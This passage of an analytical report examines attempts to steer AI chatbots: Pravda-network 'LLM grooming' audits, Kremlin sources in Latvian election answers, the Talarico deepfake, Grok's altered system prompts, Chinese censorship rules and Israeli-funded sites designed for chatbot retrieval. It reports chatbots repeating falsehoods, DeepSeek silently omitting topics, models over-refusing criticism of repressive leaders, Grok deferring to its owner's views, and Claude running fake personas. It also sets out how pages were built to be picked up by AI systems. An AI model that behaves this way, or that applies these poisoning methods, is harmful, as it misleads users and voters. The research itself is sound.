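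*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) made the network famous in March 2025. The NewsGuard study tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to Militarnyi, the chatbots repeated the claims 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time. All ten repeated at least some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda articles. According to the German broadcaster DW, some of the prompts again imitated someone trying to get the chatbot to repeat the falsehood.

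Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Their figure of 33% does not establish this, because it lacks a comparison with false claims that the network had not spread. NewsGuard's own monthly monitor allows a rough comparison, since chatbots tested that same month repeated false news claims of all kinds 30.9% of the time. The two tests used different questions and slightly different sets of chatbots, and the network may also have spread some of the claims in the monitor. Still, if mass publication had made chatbots much more likely to repeat Pravda's stories, the gap would probably be wider.

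The measured failure rate also fell quickly. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, counting refusals as failures. Counted the same way, the March figure was about 52%. NewsGuard may have chosen easier claims in May, or companies may have fixed their products after the bad publicity. If companies did fix them, a campaign that depends on these answers could lose much of its effect in two months.

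Assistants still repeat some false claims. In a 2026 test reported by Decode39, NewsGuard asked Claude about a false story that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying each month while crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft. Claude repeated the story, which eleven Pravda sites had amplified. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders since February 2022.

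### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged NewsGuard's account. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or coding scheme, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had not distinguished chatbots that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

They then ran their own audit on 22 April 2025, using the web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot 13 questions in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

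Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Just four answers did both. Most of the others that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers. It was also the least consistent, with two runs of the same question differing 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

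Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that the network's sites should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions if it had groomed the models, but only where reliable coverage was missing if data voids were the cause. All 34 citations of those sites appeared in answers to the narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to those modelled on Pravda stories. They concluded that data voids explained the pattern better, but called their study preliminary.

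The figures are useful, but the test does not really decide between data voids and grooming, because both can be true at once. An assistant may use a poor page because of a data void, and someone may have written that page to groom the assistant. An article in Lawfare treats exploiting data voids as one way to corrupt AI models deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates everything, whether or not the Western press has covered it. But publishing everything takes little effort, and it fills data voids without anyone having to find them.

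Citations also reveal little about training data. Seventeen of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not rely on a Pravda link, and the audit cannot show where those answers came from. Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the chatbots had simply made them up, because several made the same mistakes on the same questions.

If a lack of reliable pages is the problem, answers should improve once fact-checkers publish. Some evidence suggests that they do, but that publishing fact-checks doesn't fully solve the problem. Eight months after NewsGuard's original report, Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), put two of NewsGuard's prompts to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers, though Radina describes the test as anecdotal. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that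 fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

### Russian-language answers in the Latvian election

The largest audit asked about an election instead of known falsehoods. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They work at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited body in Riga. Their measure was how often an answer cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced:

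| Language and election | Answers citing hostile-state sources |
|---|---|
| Russian, Latvia | 34.6% |
| English, Latvia | 9.8% |
| Latvian, Latvia | 4.0% |
| Russian, Sweden | 20.9% |

An earlier, smaller test had similar results. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions built around Kremlin messages, and four of the five referred to Russian-funded channels or sites that spread Kremlin narratives. Four questions were too few to show how common the problem was or what caused it.

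Two of the Riga team's findings count against a covert campaign. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most came from openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers with hostile sources also did not rise before the vote, when anyone trying to influence the election would have had most reason to act. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve pages. Assistants asked a question in Russian seem to draw on the Russian-language web, where Kremlin outlets are large, established and free to read. The Swedish figure supports this explanation because it shows the same bias in a country with a different media environment. The centre exists partly to study hostile influence, so it had no obvious reason to play down a campaign.

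These results also fit poorly with the data-void explanation, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where voids should be rare. Alyukov and colleagues probably got a different result because they looked for one covert network in English, where it surfaces only when it has little competition. In Russian, state media can compete on almost any subject. Waight and colleagues had already found that the language of a question changes how favourably models describe governments, probably in part because of training data, and retrieval appears to add a further slant.

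FDD's study suggests another cause, which doesn't require a hostile plan. An analysis that Siskind cites found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. State outlets generally don't. An assistant that can't open a report from the BBC or a newspaper will use another source, which may be a state outlet.

These citations give the Kremlin exposure without any covert work, but much of it has little persuasive content. The answers in the Latvian audit were generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. The fact that a third of Russian-language answers cited a hostile source therefore does not mean that a third took Russia's side.

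The lack of a rise before the election is weaker evidence than it first appears. Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026) reports that Jānis Sārts, who heads the Riga centre, said in December that Latvia was no longer Russia's top priority and that Russia had shifted its focus to larger allies, where the effects can be greater. The audit may have found no campaign because Russia was not running much of one in Latvia. Also, a network that publishes at full volume all year would not necessarily produce a rise before an election.

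### The case for deliberate targeting

People who believe Russia is deliberately targeting AI models rely partly on statements by its own propagandists. Sadeghi and Blachez report that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Dougan later claimed that his sites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI. These statements are good evidence that some propagandists want to steer assistants, but not that they can. Dougan was addressing people who might pay for the work, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

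The Pravda network's lack of readers is another argument that it targets AI models. According to Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, an American Sunlight Project investigation found that the network published roughly three million articles a year but had almost no genuine traffic or social media following. The investigation concluded that the network existed mainly to feed AI models. That is plausible, but influence campaigns often publish material that nobody reads. Spamouflage did so for years on YouTube and Facebook, where it was not writing for AI models. A contractor paid by volume, or one trying to fill ordinary search results, would do the same.

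The British think tank Demos looked for signs of intent in the websites themselves. Its report *GEO for Geopolitics*, which Miller wrote with two colleagues, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation linked to the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The foundation's material reached assistants' answers through 437 different links, many on sites that repeated one another, so that one source looked like many. Demos found that 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers copy all the text. The writing also contained many statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution, all of which can lead models to treat a text as authoritative.

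Open access is weak evidence that the operation planned to influence AI assistants, since a website is open to crawlers unless its owner blocks them. Confident prose with plenty of numbers is weak evidence too, because it is also meant to convince people. The invented attributions and the network of supporting sites took more effort, and they show that the operation wanted its claims to look independently confirmed to any reader, human or machine.

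The same study provides the best evidence that such an operation can work. Of 3,000 answers that five leading models gave about the foundation's material, 16.6% served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% engaged with its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. These figures are not directly comparable with the Pravda network's 1% share in Latvia, because Demos tested what assistants do with one operation's material, while the Riga team tested what assistants tell people about an election. An outside campaign can influence many of the answers users get when they raise its subject and still reach very few voters overall.

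Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough to stop assistants from repeating false claims. GDI tested Claude on 34 matched questions, with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The claims were probably available on other pages too, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

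### Assistants compared with search engines

Campaigns that plant web pages have always been able to target search engines, so it is useful to compare chatbots with ordinary search results. NPR and NewsGuard did this in July 2026, using 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative and put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. A search counted as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

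In this test, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines, though they cited state media at roughly the same rate. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the claims but let falsehoods pass unchallenged more often than the lists of links did. Google's summaries were usually correct, while Microsoft Bing's usually were not. These errors matter because people see the summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Bing quickly stopped producing summaries for the failed questions after NPR shared them.

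The test was in English and used claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, some of them months old. An assistant asked about a story within hours after it appears may have nothing reliable to retrieve.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas for the American midterm elections, a man in a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of abusing a pupil while working as a teacher. The man claimed to be a former pupil and described an assault in 2012. In the political newsletter *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, Shalev (2026) describes how the video spread. Someone had opened an account on X in September with a real man's name and photograph and waited a month before posting. Fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked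 it up.

The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Shalev (2026) later reported a total of more than 1.3 million views in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) quickly exposed the video, reporting on 21 October that the man in it was not the person whose identity the account had stolen. The same day, the network-analysis company Graphika attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that makes fake whistleblower videos and had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

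Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini and AI Overview all repeated the fabricated story. The pages that AI Overview cited did not mention it. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms.

The coding rule also matters here because the literal answer to NewsGuard's question was yes, since the video did accuse him. But an answer that doesn't mention the fabrication is still seriously misleading, and it would have looked like confirmation to a voter who had seen the video and wanted to check it.

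Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once directed the US government's centre on foreign influence, sees the chatbots as a new way to launder propaganda because they presented it as an authoritative answer. She also argues that they helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The available figures do not support her claim about reach, because they measure views on X and the audience for the AI answers is unknown.

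Brandt considers it unclear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at AI models or merely benefited from them. The known preparations, a stolen identity and a set of automated accounts, were for reaching people on social media. The Lawfare article argues that some Russian operations target AI directly, but even it describes chatbots repeating Storm-1516's earlier stories as an unintended consequence. The assistants' answers depended on the video, which would have been worth making even if no assistant had mentioned it. Steering was at most an added benefit of generated propaganda, and it worked best in the hours before fact-checkers and researchers had published.

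### Who sees the answers

Auditors choose their own questions, so their failure rates cannot be used to estimate how many people are exposed to disinformation. Google told NPR that questions like those NPR tested were rare and not representative of normal use. Google has an interest in saying so, but Alyukov and colleagues similarly argue that the kind of disinformation they studied reaches a user only when the user asks a very specific question, the topic lacks good coverage and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Russian-language answers in Latvia seem to expose users without this combination of conditions, but the exposure there was mostly to links.

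Auditors also tend to use new accounts and ask each question once, while real users have account histories and can ask again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to take another look at the evidence usually produces a better answer. It is not known how many people do this.

None of these audits measured anyone's opinions, either. A voter who reads that Russia has captured a village may believe it, doubt it or forget it. The companies could at least measure exposure. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that they publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would show how often people ask the auditors' questions. In the Talarico case, Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

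## Cases in which owners or governments shaped an assistant

Audits can show that an assistant's answers lean one way, but they rarely show whether anyone intended it. In a few cases the intention is on record, because a company admitted changing its product, a government published its rules, or a contractor had to file its contract. The fullest records concern Grok, Chinese models and websites that Israel paid for. None of these records includes data on whether users changed their minds.

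### Grok

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app, but it also replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Anyone can read those replies, so changes in its behaviour are unusually easy to notice.

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it to show its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction was fairly subtle, since someone who asked who spreads misinformation could have received a normal-looking answer that omitted the two men. Users discovered it only because Grok would reveal its instructions on request.

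A much cruder change followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began replying to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said, without naming the person, that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Musk had promoted the genocide claim, but no public evidence establishes that he ordered the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes before they took effect and monitor the assistant around the clock.

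In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and later apologised. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which led Grok to echo extremist users. xAI evidently wanted a less cautious assistant, but there is no sign that it wanted this result, so a broad instruction can be an imprecise way to steer an assistant.

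Grok 4, released the next day, sometimes searched X for the opinion of its owner, Musk, before answering users who asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison examined the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company then changed the prompt.

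The *New York Times* measured less obvious changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive system prompts (*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, 2025). By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly apologised for the answer, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

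The May and July scandals are a poor guide to what a careful owner could do. The "white genocide" instruction was obvious because it affected conversations on unrelated topics. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, most users who saw the result would have had little reason to suspect anything. The shifts the *Times* found are closer to what covert steering would look like.

The reporters could also draw on xAI's prompts, which the company had started publishing after the May scandal, and on Musk's public complaints about particular answers. With a more secretive owner, researchers would need saved answers from before a shift to detect it, and they would still have to distinguish deliberate steering from the side effects of an ordinary update.

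### Whether models favour their home countries

Grok's political answers have not always matched Musk's opinions. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on four policy areas. Grok gave the lowest ratings on average but rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, very highly at a time when Musk was criticising him. Mistral did not rate Emmanuel Macron higher than the other models did.

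DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin significantly higher than the Western models did, and its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese. But it consistently preferred Macron to Xi and rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Of the countries and organisations in the study, it rated Taiwan and Japan the highest, which would be unexpected from a model built to promote Beijing's foreign policy. The study suggests that DeepSeek inherited many of its opinions from Western text in its training data, with some restraint added afterwards.

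Some of that restraint was visible in the model's written reasoning. When the researchers asked about Xi, DeepSeek routinely wrote there that it should avoid sensitive topics such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, then left them out of its answer without disclosing the omission.

The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with false statements about the leaders. A model that rated a leader more highly was more likely to accept falsehoods glorifying that leader. False attacks worked less well, as GPT agreed with them much less often and DeepSeek censored those about Xi and Macron. A government may therefore meet less resistance when it wants assistants to repeat flattering claims about itself than when it tries to smear an opponent. However, the study put statements directly to the models, whereas the fake accusation against James Talarico got through when assistants were answering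 questions about recent news.

### Censorship in China and its effects abroad

China's government shapes assistants by law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

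A 2024 technical standard made these duties more concrete. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their models should refuse, and the models had to refuse at least 95% of those tested. Providers also had to keep a second bank, including questions about China's political system and history, and the models could refuse no more than 5% of these. A company's model therefore had to give acceptable answers to questions about China rather than refuse them all.

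This government control is not covert steering, because the rules are public and many refusals are visible. In early 2025, for example, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin answers on sensitive Chinese topics and then delete them. Visible censorship can still work within China, because the state also blocks many foreign sources and most foreign assistants, but a user abroad who gets a refusal can ask ChatGPT instead. To influence foreigners, a Chinese assistant would need to give them persuasive answers with a slant they did not notice.

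The domestic rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but a model that a company sells everywhere may behave the same way abroad. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. The centre belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, and it chose which narratives to test. However, Waight and colleagues independently found that DeepSeek-R1 was far more favourable to China than GPT-4o.

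Neither result shows that anyone was targeting foreign users. Chinese-language training text and domestic censorship could together produce the same slant, and the high ratings for Taiwan and Japan count against a deliberate foreign campaign. But whatever the cause, foreign users get the slanted answers, usually without a warning. Beijing also has the legal power to demand more from Chinese developers. If it secretly asked for a few changes to answers in English, outsiders would struggle to tell them from the existing slant.

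### Reluctance to criticise repressive governments

American assistants can also protect foreign governments from criticism, apparently without anyone ordering them to. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it.

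The Board sent the requests from Australia to servers mainly in the United States, so the companies were not simply obeying the law where the user lived. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy. Other models refused to write one about Xi or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a supposed general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

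When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused at similar rates for both groups of countries. Those that gave an opinion were more likely to advise users against protesting restrictive governments, but they usually cited the danger to protesters rather than any merit in the government. They were also more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow free speech, which works against an authoritarian propagandist's aims, although discouraging protest serves them.

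The Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause. Training data, deliberate restrictions and efforts to make models cautious could all contribute. The pattern appeared in models from several competing companies, which makes a secret deal with a foreign government less likely. An auditor who found it in one company's model might easily have taken it for evidence of such a deal.

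### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

Israel's government does not control ChatGPT or Claude, so its contractors have tried to steer them from outside. Most of what is known about this comes from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), an American law that requires people doing political work in the United States for foreign clients to register, file their contracts and submit copies of what they distribute.

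Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed part of Trump's 2020 campaign. Shaw (2026) reports in *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* that Israel's foreign ministry hired the firm in August 2025 through the advertising company Havas. Sludge reported in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) that the firm registered on 18 September for a $6 million contract running to the end of the year.

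In the contract, the firm promised websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", but this was a small part of the work. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US policy towards Israel, reported that at least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, and that the firm had to achieve at least 50 million impressions a month. The reported terms set no comparable target for chatbot answers.

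The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* describes at least 11 websites that Clock Tower X was running by spring 2026, each with its own name and apparent purpose. Justorium was a law blog, Fact Signal checked facts, and Cognitura claimed to be a research and education platform. According to Shaw, within days of the Israeli and US attack on Iran in late February, the network published articles arguing that Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

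Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains how the team designed its pages. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it used. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, denied that anyone could influence AI systems directly and said the aim was to make the client's facts "eligible" for an answer.

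The campaign was open by the standards of influence operations. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots, and all 11 sites carried a disclosure. For instance, a Factsignal page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in March ends with a statement that the firm distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. The firm filed new material about every two days in July, according to a list kept by the U.S. Department of Justice.

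A disclosure at the foot of a web page reaches a chatbot user only if the assistant includes it in its answer. The user may see an Israeli government argument in the assistant's own words, or attributed only to "Justorium". The sponsor can therefore comply with the disclosure law and still remain hidden from most of the people the message reaches.

### What Israel paid for

The often-quoted figure of $46.5 million for the campaign is a misleading estimate of the cost of steering chatbots. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement worth $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. The filing contains no mention of chatbots. Its invoice schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising", and the firm described its task as supporting a nationwide campaign against antisemitism.

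Adding the original $6 million and a later $9 million brings the total to $46.5 million, although Shaw describes the $9 million as an expansion of the first contract, not a separate payment. Either way, the money also paid for social media, advertising and text messages. The label on the invoices may cover some work on the websites, but 11 websites of articles should cost only a small fraction of the total. If so, a client that could choose both methods spent most of its money on reaching people directly.

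It is also unclear how well the websites worked. Parscale's team told Axios that popular assistants were using material from the sites, but the team declined to provide data. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network.

A later investigation by Drop Site News, published in July, examined chatbot answers and training data and concluded that the Israeli effort was working, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Drop Site found the strongest influence in Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, while other chatbots frequently cited the sites without identifying them as part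 of an Israeli operation.

The results may differ because the network had grown, the testers asked different questions or the assistants had changed. Drop Site has the most extensive evidence. It found that assistants used the sites, but this does not establish its article's suggestion that tens of millions of Americans were receiving manipulated answers.

Most of the sites had only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute, so almost any effect they had on opinion must have come through assistants or search engines. Over the same period, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel rose to 60%, from 53% a year earlier, according to a Pew survey cited by Axios. This rules out any large, visible success, but the campaign may not have failed, since opinion might have fallen further without it.

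### The Hanover Institute

A second Israeli-funded effort, by the advertising firm Piro, focused more clearly on assistants. Its Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank and began publishing on 6 August 2026. *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is typical of its reports. Piro filed it with the Justice Department on 7 August. According to a note at the bottom, Piro distributes it for Havas on behalf of Israel's government advertising agency.

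The report is full of percentages, discusses the limits of its evidence and ends by connecting its subject to antisemitism. It is also easy to misread, because it says that attempts to draw antisemitic content from six models succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, "averaging 75.7%". That average covers eight kinds of bias, while the six figures for antisemitism average about 51%. An assistant that copied the sentence could mislead readers without inventing anything.

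Most Hanover headlines are questions that someone might type into a chatbot. This is sensible, since Martinez's survey found that pages benefit most from closely matching the user's question. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site also has an llms.txt file, which helps language models read its pages. Detection software classified all three articles that 404 Media tested as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 others with a different detector, which flagged 11 with high confidence. Such software makes mistakes, but the two results agree, and AI-generated text would explain how the institute published over 100 reports in under two weeks.

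404 Media reviewed invoices for $900,000 to develop the project and $100,000 for two further months. The larger invoice also covered scriptwriting, audience research and distribution on social media, so the total is again an upper limit on the cost of the articles. Piro's filing describes factual materials for the American public and does not state an intention to influence AI, but a month earlier Piro's co-founder had advertised on LinkedIn that the firm could do this.

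Reports of success again conflict. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing Hanover articles. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* attributes the positive tests to Piro, which had an interest in the result. In Novara's tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use the institute's work.

### How the cases came to light

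| Case | What exposed it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Users asked to see the system prompt | Days after Grok 3's release |
| Grok, May 2025 | Replies about an unrelated subject | Hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic public posts | Hours |
| Chinese assistants | Published rules and visible refusals | The rules were public from the start |
| Clock Tower X | Its own foreign-agent filing | Within 18 days of registering |
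| Hanover Institute | Piro's foreign-agent filing | Within about two weeks of its first articles |

A careful and secretive actor could have avoided nearly everything in the middle column by confining the slant to a few topics, hiding the system prompt or using fine-tuning, and not registering as a foreign agent. The law requires registration, but the Washington Examiner points out that some people working for foreign governments don't register.

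Known cases cannot show how common covert steering is. If five companies were secretly steering their assistants and each had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance that all five would stay hidden is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a 50% chance of exposure, it would be about 3%. Nobody knows how likely exposure is for a subtle change made from inside a company, so the absence of a proven case is only weak evidence that there are none, and it is not evidence that there are any.

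Steering an assistant from outside is harder to hide than steering by its owner, because the planted pages have to be public for the assistant to find them. Viginum exposed the Pravda network without relying on a contract or a confession. An owner can change a model's parameters without publishing anything, and the main risk of exposure comes from employees who know about the change.

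## Takedown reports and field studies of propaganda campaigns

AI-generated propaganda has to appear in public, so it leaves more evidence than a change inside an assistant. OpenAI, Meta, X and other companies look for covert campaigns on their services and ban the accounts behind them. Many also publish takedown reports describing who ran a campaign, how it used AI and how far its content spread. OpenAI's reports are especially useful because its investigators can read what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. They show that AI saved operators a good deal of work but rarely helped them reach an audience.

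### The Breakout Scale

Many takedown reports rate an operation on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far it spreads. Ben Nimmo published it through the Brookings Institution before he became an investigator at OpenAI. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, considers whether an operation stays on one platform, whether it stays in one community, and whether it gets beyond social media:

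| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Media outside the social platforms carry its content |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

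An investigator can usually apply the scale from public evidence, without knowing how many people saw a post. But the scale therefore measures only the kind of audience an operation reached, not its size. If the fake Talarico video had stayed on X, it would have ranked no higher than Category Two, however many people watched it. An article with a few hundred readers can reach Category Four if a genuine news outlet publishes it.

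The scale also measures spread rather than persuasion. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for operations that need to go viral but less well for others. An operation to harass a single exile, for instance, needs to reach only that person.

### Reports from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first detailed report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), found that the campaigns had not significantly increased their audiences by using OpenAI's services. None of them relied on AI-generated content alone. Nimmo, who was by then at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

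A year later, Anthropic described a more ambitious use of AI in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of genuine accounts. None of their content went viral, but the service seems to have cared more about building long-lasting, believable accounts with moderate opinions. Anthropic could not tell whether the interactions changed anyone's mind.

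Other companies described similar uses. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that influence operators were using Gemini for research, translation, personas and messages, and that it raised their productivity more than it gave them new abilities. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 covered networks from China, Iran and Romania that the company had removed before they built up genuine audiences. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) counted more than 200 cases in one month in which foreign adversaries had created fake content with AI, over twice as many as in the same month of 2024. The count shows that operators were adopting AI, but it doesn't measure how many people saw their work.

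### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators were probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for Chinese provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to write short English comments in which invented Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills.

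Some of this material was close to ordinary political argument, and it misled readers mainly about who was speaking. The operators took a regional newspaper's report on the prices a power grid operator pays to secure enough capacity, and asked ChatGPT to turn it into comic strips. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the strips next to links to genuine news stories.

The same operators also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and messaged a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel, encouraging him to talk about American failures. If this had worked, a real person with an existing audience would have delivered their message.

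The team also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins, clean up lists of usernames and edit work reports. One report laid out a plan for Facebook in which staff would build personas around daily life, keep backup accounts, test different topics and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising. The team had studied Facebook's groups, hashtags and recommendation system in detail. However, OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

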